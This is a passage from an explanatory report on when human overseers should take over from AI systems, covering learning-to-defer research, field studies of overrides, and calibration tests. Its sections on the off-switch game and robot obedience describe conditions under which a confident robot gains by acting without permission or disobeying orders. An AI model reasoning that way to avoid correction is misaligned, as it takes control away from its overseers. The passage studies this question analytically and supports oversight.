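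This training recovers the comparative inequality. Let $q$ be the probability that the expert is right in cases the software cannot distinguish from this one. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, when the training loss is at its minimum, the share of each answer is its probability of being correct divided by $1+q$, and the share of "defer" is $q$ divided by $1+q$. The denominators are equal, so comparing the shares is the same as comparing the probabilities. If the best answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has an 80% chance, the shares are about 0.39 and 0.44, and the software defers. This version has no handover cost, but Mozannar and Sontag note that one is easy to add.

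The method doesn't rely on anyone's stated confidence, which was of little use in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. It can also learn that an expert does well on a certain type of case without learning why. But it can't detect that the expert has useful information in a particular case if nothing in the software's data indicates it. An overseer can, so the overseer still needs the power to take over from a deferral system. The training data can also be expensive, because someone has to establish the correct answers and experts have to answer many cases that the software will later handle alone.

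### Cases that only one side can tell apart

Training the most accurate system possible and then deciding when a person should replace it can fail. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the software can draw only a simple boundary between answers. Software trained alone on both groups fits neither. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

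Greenwood and colleagues show how large the effect can be when the person and the machine see different things. Their example uses a grid of 16 equally likely situations, each with a number that represents the right action, such as the most a buyer should pay for an item. The person sees only the situation's row, and the machine sees only its column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
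|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person knows that the right action in row 3 is always 40. The machine can't distinguish row 3 from the others, so if it trains on all 16 situations, row 3 distorts its answers in the other rows. It could instead train only on rows 1, 2 and 4. The next table gives the average loss for each design, where loss is the squared distance from the right action. In the team column, the person acts in row 3 and the machine acts in the other rows.

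| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 272 | 272 | 0 | 272 | 204 | |
| Machine trained on all rows | 70 | 78 | 590 | 70 | 202 | 54.5 |
| Machine trained on rows 1, 2 and 4 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 1,049 | 3.6 | 268 | 5.3 |

The specialised machine performs worse alone than the general one, but the team's loss is about a tenth as large with the specialised machine, so choosing the machine with the higher overall accuracy would make the team perform worse.

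With the specialised design, the loss in row 3 is 1,049 instead of 590 if the person fails to take over. The better a system fits a particular division of labour, the more harm a missed takeover can do, so this kind of design suits class rules that people follow reliably.

The best division may be hard to find. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance efficiently. A practical alternative is to see where people use the machine, retrain it on those cases and repeat. In simulations this often worked well, though it didn't always find the best design.

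Sometimes combining the system's and the overseer's information works better than choosing which of them decides. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four equally likely answers, where the software's information narrows them to two and the expert's narrows them to a different two. Each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them in advance can do better, but their combined information always identifies the answer. In such cases, the overseer should give the system the missing information instead of taking over, if the design allows it.

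### When the overseer's skill changes

A comparison between the overseer and the AI system can become wrong within hours if the overseer's accuracy changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In the invented example, if the overseer's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, there is no longer a case for taking over the 50 sound decisions.

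Mou and colleagues let the expert's probability of being right vary over time. Their software estimates it from the case's position in the session and whether the expert's recent answers were correct. They tested it on image classification with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with standard learning to defer. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy also improved in a test on chest X-rays, but for that test they had exaggerated the drift in the expert's accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart.

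Most of the gain on the image task came from accounting for the expert's usual decline over a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. This suggests that if the decline is predictable, a simple rule such as fewer takeovers late in a shift could provide much of the benefit. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. However, the software gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from cases it passes to them. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it may never detect their recovery, so Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case as a check.

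Takeovers can also cause the decline. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose workload grows with each case they handle. Their accuracy improves as they warm up and then falls. In one simulated pattern, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. A takeover can therefore make the person worse at later cases, which the simple inequality leaves out. It may be best to let the system handle a moderately difficult case now and save the person for a harder one.

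Zhang and colleagues assume that the person tires only from the cases they handle. This is reasonable for a specialist who receives occasional referrals, but less so for an overseer who has to watch everything the system does, since monitoring is tiring too. They also simulated the fatigue patterns, so their results don't show how many takeovers a real overseer can manage.

### How authority affects effort

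An overseer's performance can also depend on who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses this with an economic model. An organisation gives either an employee or an AI the authority to choose a project. The AI identifies the organisation's best option with probability $E$. The employee chooses how hard to investigate the options, and more effort gives a better chance of telling them apart. Whoever lacks authority can still make a recommendation, which takes effect if the other side has found nothing.

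The employee works harder when they have authority, because their effort then lets them choose the option they like best even when the AI has found something. When the AI has authority, the employee's effort makes a difference only if the AI finds nothing. In both arrangements, the employee's effort falls as the AI improves.

For any fixed level of effort, the organisation in this model does at least as well by giving the AI authority. But doing so can reduce the employee's effort enough to leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the AI succeeds 60% of the time, the employee's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the organisation as the best one, and the AI's choice is worth half as much to the employee as their own favourite. With a quadratic cost of effort, the employee learns the options with probability 0.7 if they have authority and 0.4 if the AI has it. If the best option is worth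 1 to the organisation, its expected payoff is 0.81 under human authority and about 0.74 under AI authority.

A better AI can even make the organisation worse off. Under the same assumptions, with the AI in charge, raising the AI's success rate from 20% to 40% lowers the expected value from about 0.78 to 0.72, because the employee puts in so much less effort. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might sometimes prefer a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available.

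This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. But it shows a weakness in the inequality, which treats the overseer's expected loss as a fixed property of the person. If an organisation measures how well people do when they are in charge and then gives the system most of the authority, the measurements may no longer apply, so it should measure overseers under the rule it intends to use.

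### Interventions in robot learning

Robot researchers often need a model of when people intervene, because they use the interventions as training data. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, assume a version of the comparative trigger. The person is likely to intervene when

$$Q(s, a_H) > Q(s, a_R) + \delta$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a_H$ is the person's action, $a_R$ is the robot's action, and $Q$ is the total future reward that the person expects after each action. The margin $\delta$ serves as the handover cost. To allow for human inconsistency, the simulated person intervenes with high probability, such as 95%, when the inequality holds, and with 5% probability when it doesn't.

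The robot then receives a penalty for the step just before each intervention and no reward or penalty otherwise, so it learns to avoid situations that make people step in. Luo and colleagues argue that recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has identified a real problem, but the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than brake at the last moment.

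In a simulated task where a robotic hand rotates a pen, good timing of interventions was valuable even though the simulated expert was bad at the task. The expert scored only about 10% of a reference expert's score, but a robot that learned from the expert's interventions reached about 64%. With interventions at random times, the robot reached only 28%. Performance also fell as the expert's estimates of $Q$ became less accurate.

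An overseer can be good at spotting a poor action but bad at replacing it with a better one. The comparative trigger then gives them no reason to take over, so they should stop the system or, if there is time, call someone more skilled.

*MILE* explicitly models the effort of intervening. When intervening is difficult, the person does so only if their own action seems far better than the robot's, but when it takes no effort, they may intervene continually. An override button that makes takeovers easier will therefore probably lead to more needless ones as well as fewer missed ones.

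These models are assumptions about people, and the evidence for them is mixed. In a study by Luo and colleagues, a real robot arm supervised by a human operator learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. This shows that human interventions can be useful, but not that the operator was following the inequality. The study of eight human supervisors in *Q-OIL* is a more direct check. If people followed the inequality and judged the values accurately, almost all their corrections would have improved on the robot's action, but a large share did not. A comparative trigger may therefore describe people's intentions better than their results.

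### When the comparison scores the wrong objective

All these methods assume that the organisation is measuring the right loss. Suppose a hospital scores its scheduling software on waiting times, and a nurse overrides it so that a frightened patient can stay with a familiar doctor. The wait gets longer, so the takeover looks needless in the records. The nurse may still have made the better decision, because the score leaves out something the hospital cares about. This is a reason not to make an overseer's authority depend on measured performance alone.

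*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument from the robot's side. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it has incomplete information about what the human values. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates that its action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real, and will allow the good action and block the bad one, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 8. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch working, even though its action is probably good by its own estimate.

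The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. In this example, if the human makes the wrong choice more than a third of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they proved that the incentive to wait is

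$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$\pi'$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and when the human's choices follow the action's value more closely. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to accept correction from a human who sometimes errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also find that uncertainty matters when the human isn't fully rational.

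An organisation that applies the comparative inequality and fully trusts its measure of loss is in the same position as the robot that is certain. It will treat every override that increases the measured loss as a human error. If it accepts that the measure might be wrong, it can also treat such an override as evidence about what the measure leaves out.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. A robot that infers those preferences from a person's orders can do better on average than one that always obeys, as long as its model of the person is correct. Obedience is always best only if the person never makes mistakes.

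The condition about the model is important. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

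Both papers concern whether a system should accept human control, not when a person should exercise it. An organisation can use the comparative inequality to advise overseers on when to take over, without requiring them to prove first that they would do better. It can address the toddler problem by setting standards for who becomes an overseer. The case for unconditional authority is strongest for stopping the system when that is safe, because the overseer only needs to recognise that something is wrong.

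Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys a person's first few orders and records how often it would have disobeyed. A robot with a good model should almost always agree with a person's first order if it uses the method of inference they recommend, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is wrong. An organisation could try something similar when it introduces a system. If most early overrides by experienced overseers count as mistakes under the chosen measure, the organisation should check the measure before it restricts the overseers.

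## Testing whether overseers know when they will do better

The comparative trigger depends on overseers knowing roughly when they would do better than the system. Some of the earliest evidence on how people judge this comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation written under Neville Moray, had operators run the plant with three automatic controllers that they could also work by hand. The operators rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. A model based on those ratings and each person's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the controllers. Lee and Moray wrote in a 1994 article that operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took manual control when the opposite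 was true.

These operators followed something like the comparative trigger without being told to. But the ratings recorded only what they believed, so we can't tell from them whether the operators were right. A fault also affected trust over several later trials, so an operator might still be working by hand after the reason for doing so had gone. The operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes to automation, which have little to do with who would do better in a given case. The experiments are more than 30 years old and the plant was simple, but a modern test can start from the same two ratings, as long as it also scores the outcome.

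### The broken leg

The classic argument for a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would disregard the prediction. The formula hasn't malfunctioned, because nobody designed it to account for broken legs, so a strict malfunction trigger wouldn't prompt an override.

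Meehl was skeptical of overrides, though, and much of his book argues that simple formulas predict at least as well as clinicians. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concludes that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override the formula. The doctor can verify it, the formula has no input for it, and it almost settles by itself whether the professor will see the film. The formula also has no input for a feeling that the professor won't like the film, but that feeling is much weaker evidence. Overseers have hunches far more often than they have evidence as strong as a broken leg, and a hunch can feel just as convincing.

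### Why chosen takeovers disappoint

Even an overseer who isn't generally overconfident will usually gain less from taking control than they expected. They take over when they estimate that their advantage over the AI is large. Some of these estimates are high because the advantage is real, and others because the overseer has overestimated it, so choosing cases with high estimates also selects for overestimates.

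A hypothetical dispatcher oversees route-planning software and can replan any delivery route by hand. Her advantage on a route is the number of minutes she would save compared with the software. Over all routes, her true advantage has a mean of −2 minutes and a standard deviation of 2, so she would do better on about 16% of them. She estimates her advantage on each route with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.

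If $D$ is her true advantage, $S$ is her estimate, and both the advantage and the error follow normal distributions, then

$$E[D \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(S - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean advantage, $\sigma_D$ is its standard deviation and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error. The fraction is the share of the variance in her estimates that comes from real differences between routes. Here it is one half, so the expected advantage is half the estimate minus 1:

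$$E[D \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2}S - 1$$

When she estimates that she would save one minute, she should expect to lose half a minute. She breaks even at an estimate of +2 minutes, so she should take over only when her estimate is higher. The table compares possible rules over 1,000 routes.

| Rule | Takeovers | Average estimate (minutes) | Average true advantage (minutes) | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
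| Never take over | 0 | | | 0 |
| Take over if the estimate is above 0 | 240 | +1.7 | −0.2 | −40 |
| Take over if the estimate is above +2 | 79 | +3.3 | +0.6 | +50 |
| Take over if the true advantage is above 0 | 159 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +167 |

The last row assumes that she knows her true advantage exactly. If she takes over whenever her estimate is positive, she expects to save 1.7 minutes each time but actually makes deliveries slightly slower. If she waits for an estimate of +2, she does save time, but only a fifth of what she expects. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this kind of disappointment "the optimizer's curse", and it affects anyone who picks the best-looking option from a set of noisy estimates.

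The right threshold depends on how accurate the dispatcher's estimates are. If her error had a standard deviation of only half a minute, the threshold would fall to about +0.1. This is why someone who knows about a broken leg can act on it at once. If a handover added half a minute, the original threshold would rise from +2 to +3. Overseers also need stronger reasons to overrule a system as it gets better. If the software improved until the dispatcher's average advantage was −4 minutes, the threshold would rise to +4.

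Some people may already discount their hunches this way before they state an estimate. Applying the formula to those estimates would discount the hunches twice, so an organisation has to measure how estimates relate to results before it sets a threshold.

### Bail judges

The most detailed field study of overrides concerns American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

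A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people. To separate that preference from skill at predicting misconduct, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

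Those better judges would be hard to identify from a log of overrides, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their demographics, political affiliations and years of experience were also similar, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

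The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods after they heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The better judges showed no such drop.

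A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. This is the main difficulty in the study, because the algorithm would have released some of them. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all of these defendants would have offended, to 98%, if all of them would have behaved well. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released nearly everyone, so the trend across judges shows roughly what the misconduct rate would be if the court released everybody. That estimate was 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the defendants whom the judges did release. Several other ways of extending the trend gave similar results, but the 90% figure still depends on extrapolation.

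The judges also had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. An overseer who can question a patient or inspect a machine might do better.

Pressure to perform doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior shortly after the vote.

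### Hiring managers

The evidence on hiring supports the same conclusion, though the researchers had less information. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whom they liked. The firms cared a great deal about how long workers stayed, because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

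Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%. The data from after its introduction covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant over a higher-rated one, and adjusted for how many exceptions each applicant pool made possible. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even when hiring at the same location from similar pools.

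This comparison between managers doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. To examine individual decisions more closely, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired first was 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. So the clearest losses came from hiring the lowest-rated applicants.

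The data don't show who turned down a job offer. If every green applicant declined and the manager then hired a yellow, that hire appears in the data as an exception, even though the manager didn't choose to make one. This should happen less often in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the main result held in those pools. Passed-over applicants who were never hired have no job tenure to measure.

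Managers might also have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. They caution that managers' private impressions could be more useful in skilled jobs, or where the manager will supervise the person hired.

### Forecasters and merchants

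Sales forecasting is a better place to study overrides, because the company eventually learns its actual sales and can score both the software's forecast and the adjusted one against them. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts collected from four British-based companies. On average, staff adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts, often by trivial amounts. They seemed to make some adjustments mainly to show that they were still doing their jobs.

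In the three companies that weren't retailers, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Larger adjustments tended to help more than small ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters need nerve to make a big change, so they make one only when they have a good reason, such as reliable news about a coming event. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism about promotions and price cuts.

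At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, rather than the most likely level of sales, so the error measured something they weren't trying to do. Their actual problem was that they had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

A later paper, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely than downward ones to reduce accuracy, and there was little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked.

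A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make more money, so two field experiments at car-parts retailers measured profit. In the first, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced its profitability by 5.77% on average (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*). Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products.

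The second experiment found the opposite average effect. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. The results may differ because these merchants corrected an input and left the final calculation to the algorithm, but the experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

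The gains again came from particular types of product. In their web appendix, which covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products, Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by gross profit the year before. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the net gain from human adjustments, and adjustments reduced profits in three of the lower tenths. Merchants cut the average squared forecasting error by about 60% for growing products but barely changed it for established ones. A merchant's knowledge should be most useful for new products, because software has little sales history to learn from.

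The appendix also shows why useful knowledge isn't enough. If $\varepsilon$ is the software's error and $\eta$ is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the new error is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

The adjustment always adds its own variance, $\sigma_\eta^2$, so it reduces the total only if it opposes the software's error strongly enough for the last term to outweigh $\sigma_\eta^2$. In the experiment, adjustments added about 2,361 units of variance and removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of roughly 1,770. A merchant with slightly worse information could have adjusted forecasts in the right direction on average and still made them less accurate.

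Experiments like these avoid much of the guesswork in the bail and hiring studies because they compare products left to the software with similar products that merchants could adjust. They can show which types of override help on average, but not whether a particular override helped, because they can't show what would have happened to that product without the merchant's change.

### Reactions to a visible error

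Overseers sometimes override a system wrongly because they misjudge the system rather than themselves. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid a bonus for accuracy. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar errors.

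A recent and memorable mistake by the system can therefore lead an overseer to overestimate the advantage of taking over. The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. An organisation could allow small corrections freely and ask for reasons before large ones. However, Fildes and Goodwin found that small corrections were mostly a waste of time, so the benefit would be in keeping people from rejecting the system altogether.

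People aren't always averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. All of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, so they aren't a reliable guide to whether a particular group of overseers today will favor or distrust algorithmic advice.

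### Who does well when people have the last word

Across many tasks, people seem to make better use of AI advice when they are good at the task themselves. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

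Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The difference between the combination and the better of the two, measured in standard deviations as Hedges' g, was −0.23 overall. It was +0.46 where people were better than the AI and −0.54 where the AI was better.

They illustrate the pattern with one set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

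| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The selection effect is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require any difference in self-knowledge. When the AI is much better on average, a person needs a larger estimated advantage to justify overruling it. Someone who overrules the AI whenever they estimate any advantage will do more damage on hotel reviews than on birds, even if their estimates are equally noisy in both.

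Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments tried deciding in advance which parts of the task should go to the person, and their average of +0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and all the experiments predate the current generation of AI models. Current models outperform people at more tasks than the systems of 2023 did, so the −0.54 group is now the more relevant one for many overseers.

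### Judging oneself against a language model

Recent work on language models suggests that people misjudge both their own performance and the AI's. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. All participants were rating work done with ChatGPT's help, so the study doesn't show how well they could have predicted which of its answers to overrule.

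*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that users also tended to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An overseer who reads a long explanation may therefore leave the model in control when a shorter one would have prompted them to take over.

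Experience might correct these errors, but *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that learning can be slow even for someone who learns efficiently. Suppose a doctor has five levels of confidence that a patient needs treatment, and the AI reports its own confidence as one of 20 levels. In the worst case, she has to learn the right decision separately for each of the 100 combinations.

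The task is much easier if the doctor's confidence and the AI's are *aligned*, meaning that the patient's chance of needing treatment never falls when either one rises. She then needs only five cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence, and treats the patient if the AI's confidence is above the cut-off for her level. Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that under alignment, how much she loses while learning no longer has to grow with the number of levels the AI reports. On data from two studies of people assisted by AI, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that did not, even when the alignment was imperfect.

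These results assume that after every decision, the person learns how both choices would have turned out. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive often gets this feedback, but a bail judge who detains someone never learns what would have happened if she had released them. Years of experience may therefore teach her very little about her own overrides.

### A calibration test

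An organisation can test whether its overseers know when they will do better than the AI system by treating each takeover as a forecast that they will. The test needs these steps.

1. Before a takeover, the overseer records the type of case, the system's output, the action they would take instead, and their expected advantage as a number. If answers are simply right or wrong, they can give the chance that each side is right and subtract one from the other.
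2. The organisation establishes how both actions would have turned out.
3. It calculates the actual advantage, which is the system's loss minus the overseer's loss, and subtracts any handover cost that the loss doesn't already include.
4. It groups takeovers with similar expected advantages and plots each group's average expected advantage against its average actual advantage.
5. It allows discretionary takeovers only for the people and case types where the actual advantage is reliably above zero.

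The second step is the hardest, although a sales forecasting team only has to wait for the sales figures. A radiologist and the software can judge the same scans before anyone confirms the diagnosis, and a carmaker can simulate what its car would have done. Where none of this is possible, the organisation can grant most requests for a takeover but leave the system in control for a randomly chosen few, then compare the results of the two groups. This is only acceptable if mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Overseers should also give estimates for a random sample of cases in which they wouldn't normally take over, because a record of takeovers doesn't include the cases where they should have taken over but didn't.

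For a perfectly calibrated overseer, the points lie on the diagonal, where expected and actual advantage are equal. The dispatcher's points would lie on a line with half that slope, and her actual advantage would be zero when she expects +2. She fails a strict test of calibration, but her estimates are still useful because the organisation can tell her to take over only when they reach +2. If the points run parallel to the diagonal but below it, the overseer is too optimistic by a constant amount, which they can subtract from their estimates. A flat line below zero is worse, because the estimates carry no information about when to take over and no threshold will help.

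The test needs more data than most organisations might expect. Suppose that in 25% of takeovers the overseer is right and the system would have been wrong, and in 15% the overseer is wrong and the system would have been right. The overseer then prevents a net ten errors per 100 takeovers. Even with a benefit this substantial, it would take about 300 takeovers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At 65 takeovers per 1,000 decisions, as in the earlier invented example of the two triggers, that means more than 4,600 decisions by one person. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show reliably how good each judge was.

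It therefore makes sense to test types of case first, pooling the results of all overseers. The spare-parts experiments could identify growing products as suited to human judgement without rating individual merchants. An organisation with enough data can then test individual overseers within the case types that pass.

Choosing the best performers also brings back the selection effect. If 60 overseers had no advantage over the system, a test that wrongly passes 5% of such people would pass about three of them, and their records would look impressive. The organisation should confirm each pass on new cases before relying on it, and repeat the test after a major software update.

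Overseers who don't pass the test can still stop the system when that is safe, act on detected faults, and report what they think the system is missing. Banning all their other overrides would fit badly with Article 14 of the AI Act, so a safer restriction is to have them get a second opinion from a colleague who has passed, if there is time.

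## Measuring the cost of needless takeovers

A calibration test measures how often an overseer's takeovers fail to help, but not how much harm each one does. A radiologist who ignores the software's correct reading and reaches the same diagnosis herself loses only a few minutes, but a driver who grabs the wheel from a car that was steering safely may cause a crash.

### Four costs

| Cost | Meaning | How to measure it |
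|---|---|---|
| Disrupted work | The system would have succeeded, but the takeover makes the result worse | Compare results on the same or similar cases with and without takeovers |
| Handover cost | The overseer does worse because they start partway through | Compare people who take over partway with people in control from the start |
| Delay | The task, or other work waiting for it, finishes later | Compare completion times with and without takeovers |
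| Attention | The overseer has less time for other work | Record minutes spent, cases reviewed and switches between tasks |

These costs overlap. A rushed handover may cause the work to fail, so an organisation that scores the final results of takeovers has already counted the errors from the handover and shouldn't add them again as a separate cost.

Disrupted work is the hardest of the four to measure, because a good result after a takeover doesn't show that the takeover was needed. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that AI agents made in web and desktop tasks. The agents corrected 725 of them, or 52%, without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, so an overseer who took over at every error would often have fixed something the agent was about to fix itself. But waiting can also cause long delays, since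 the slowest recovery took 78 steps. Even when an agent corrected all its errors, it completed the task only 60% of the time.

Recovery rates can make an intervention look far better than it is. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) tested software at Meta that detects misbehaviour by a coding agent and sends the agent corrective guidance. In sessions with a single correction, the agent recovered 91% of the time, but some of those agents would have recovered anyway. The software's checks found a problem 18.6% of the time when it gave no guidance and 15.1% of the time when it did. The guidance therefore reduced misbehaviour by about a fifth, which is useful but a much smaller effect than the 91% recovery rate suggests.

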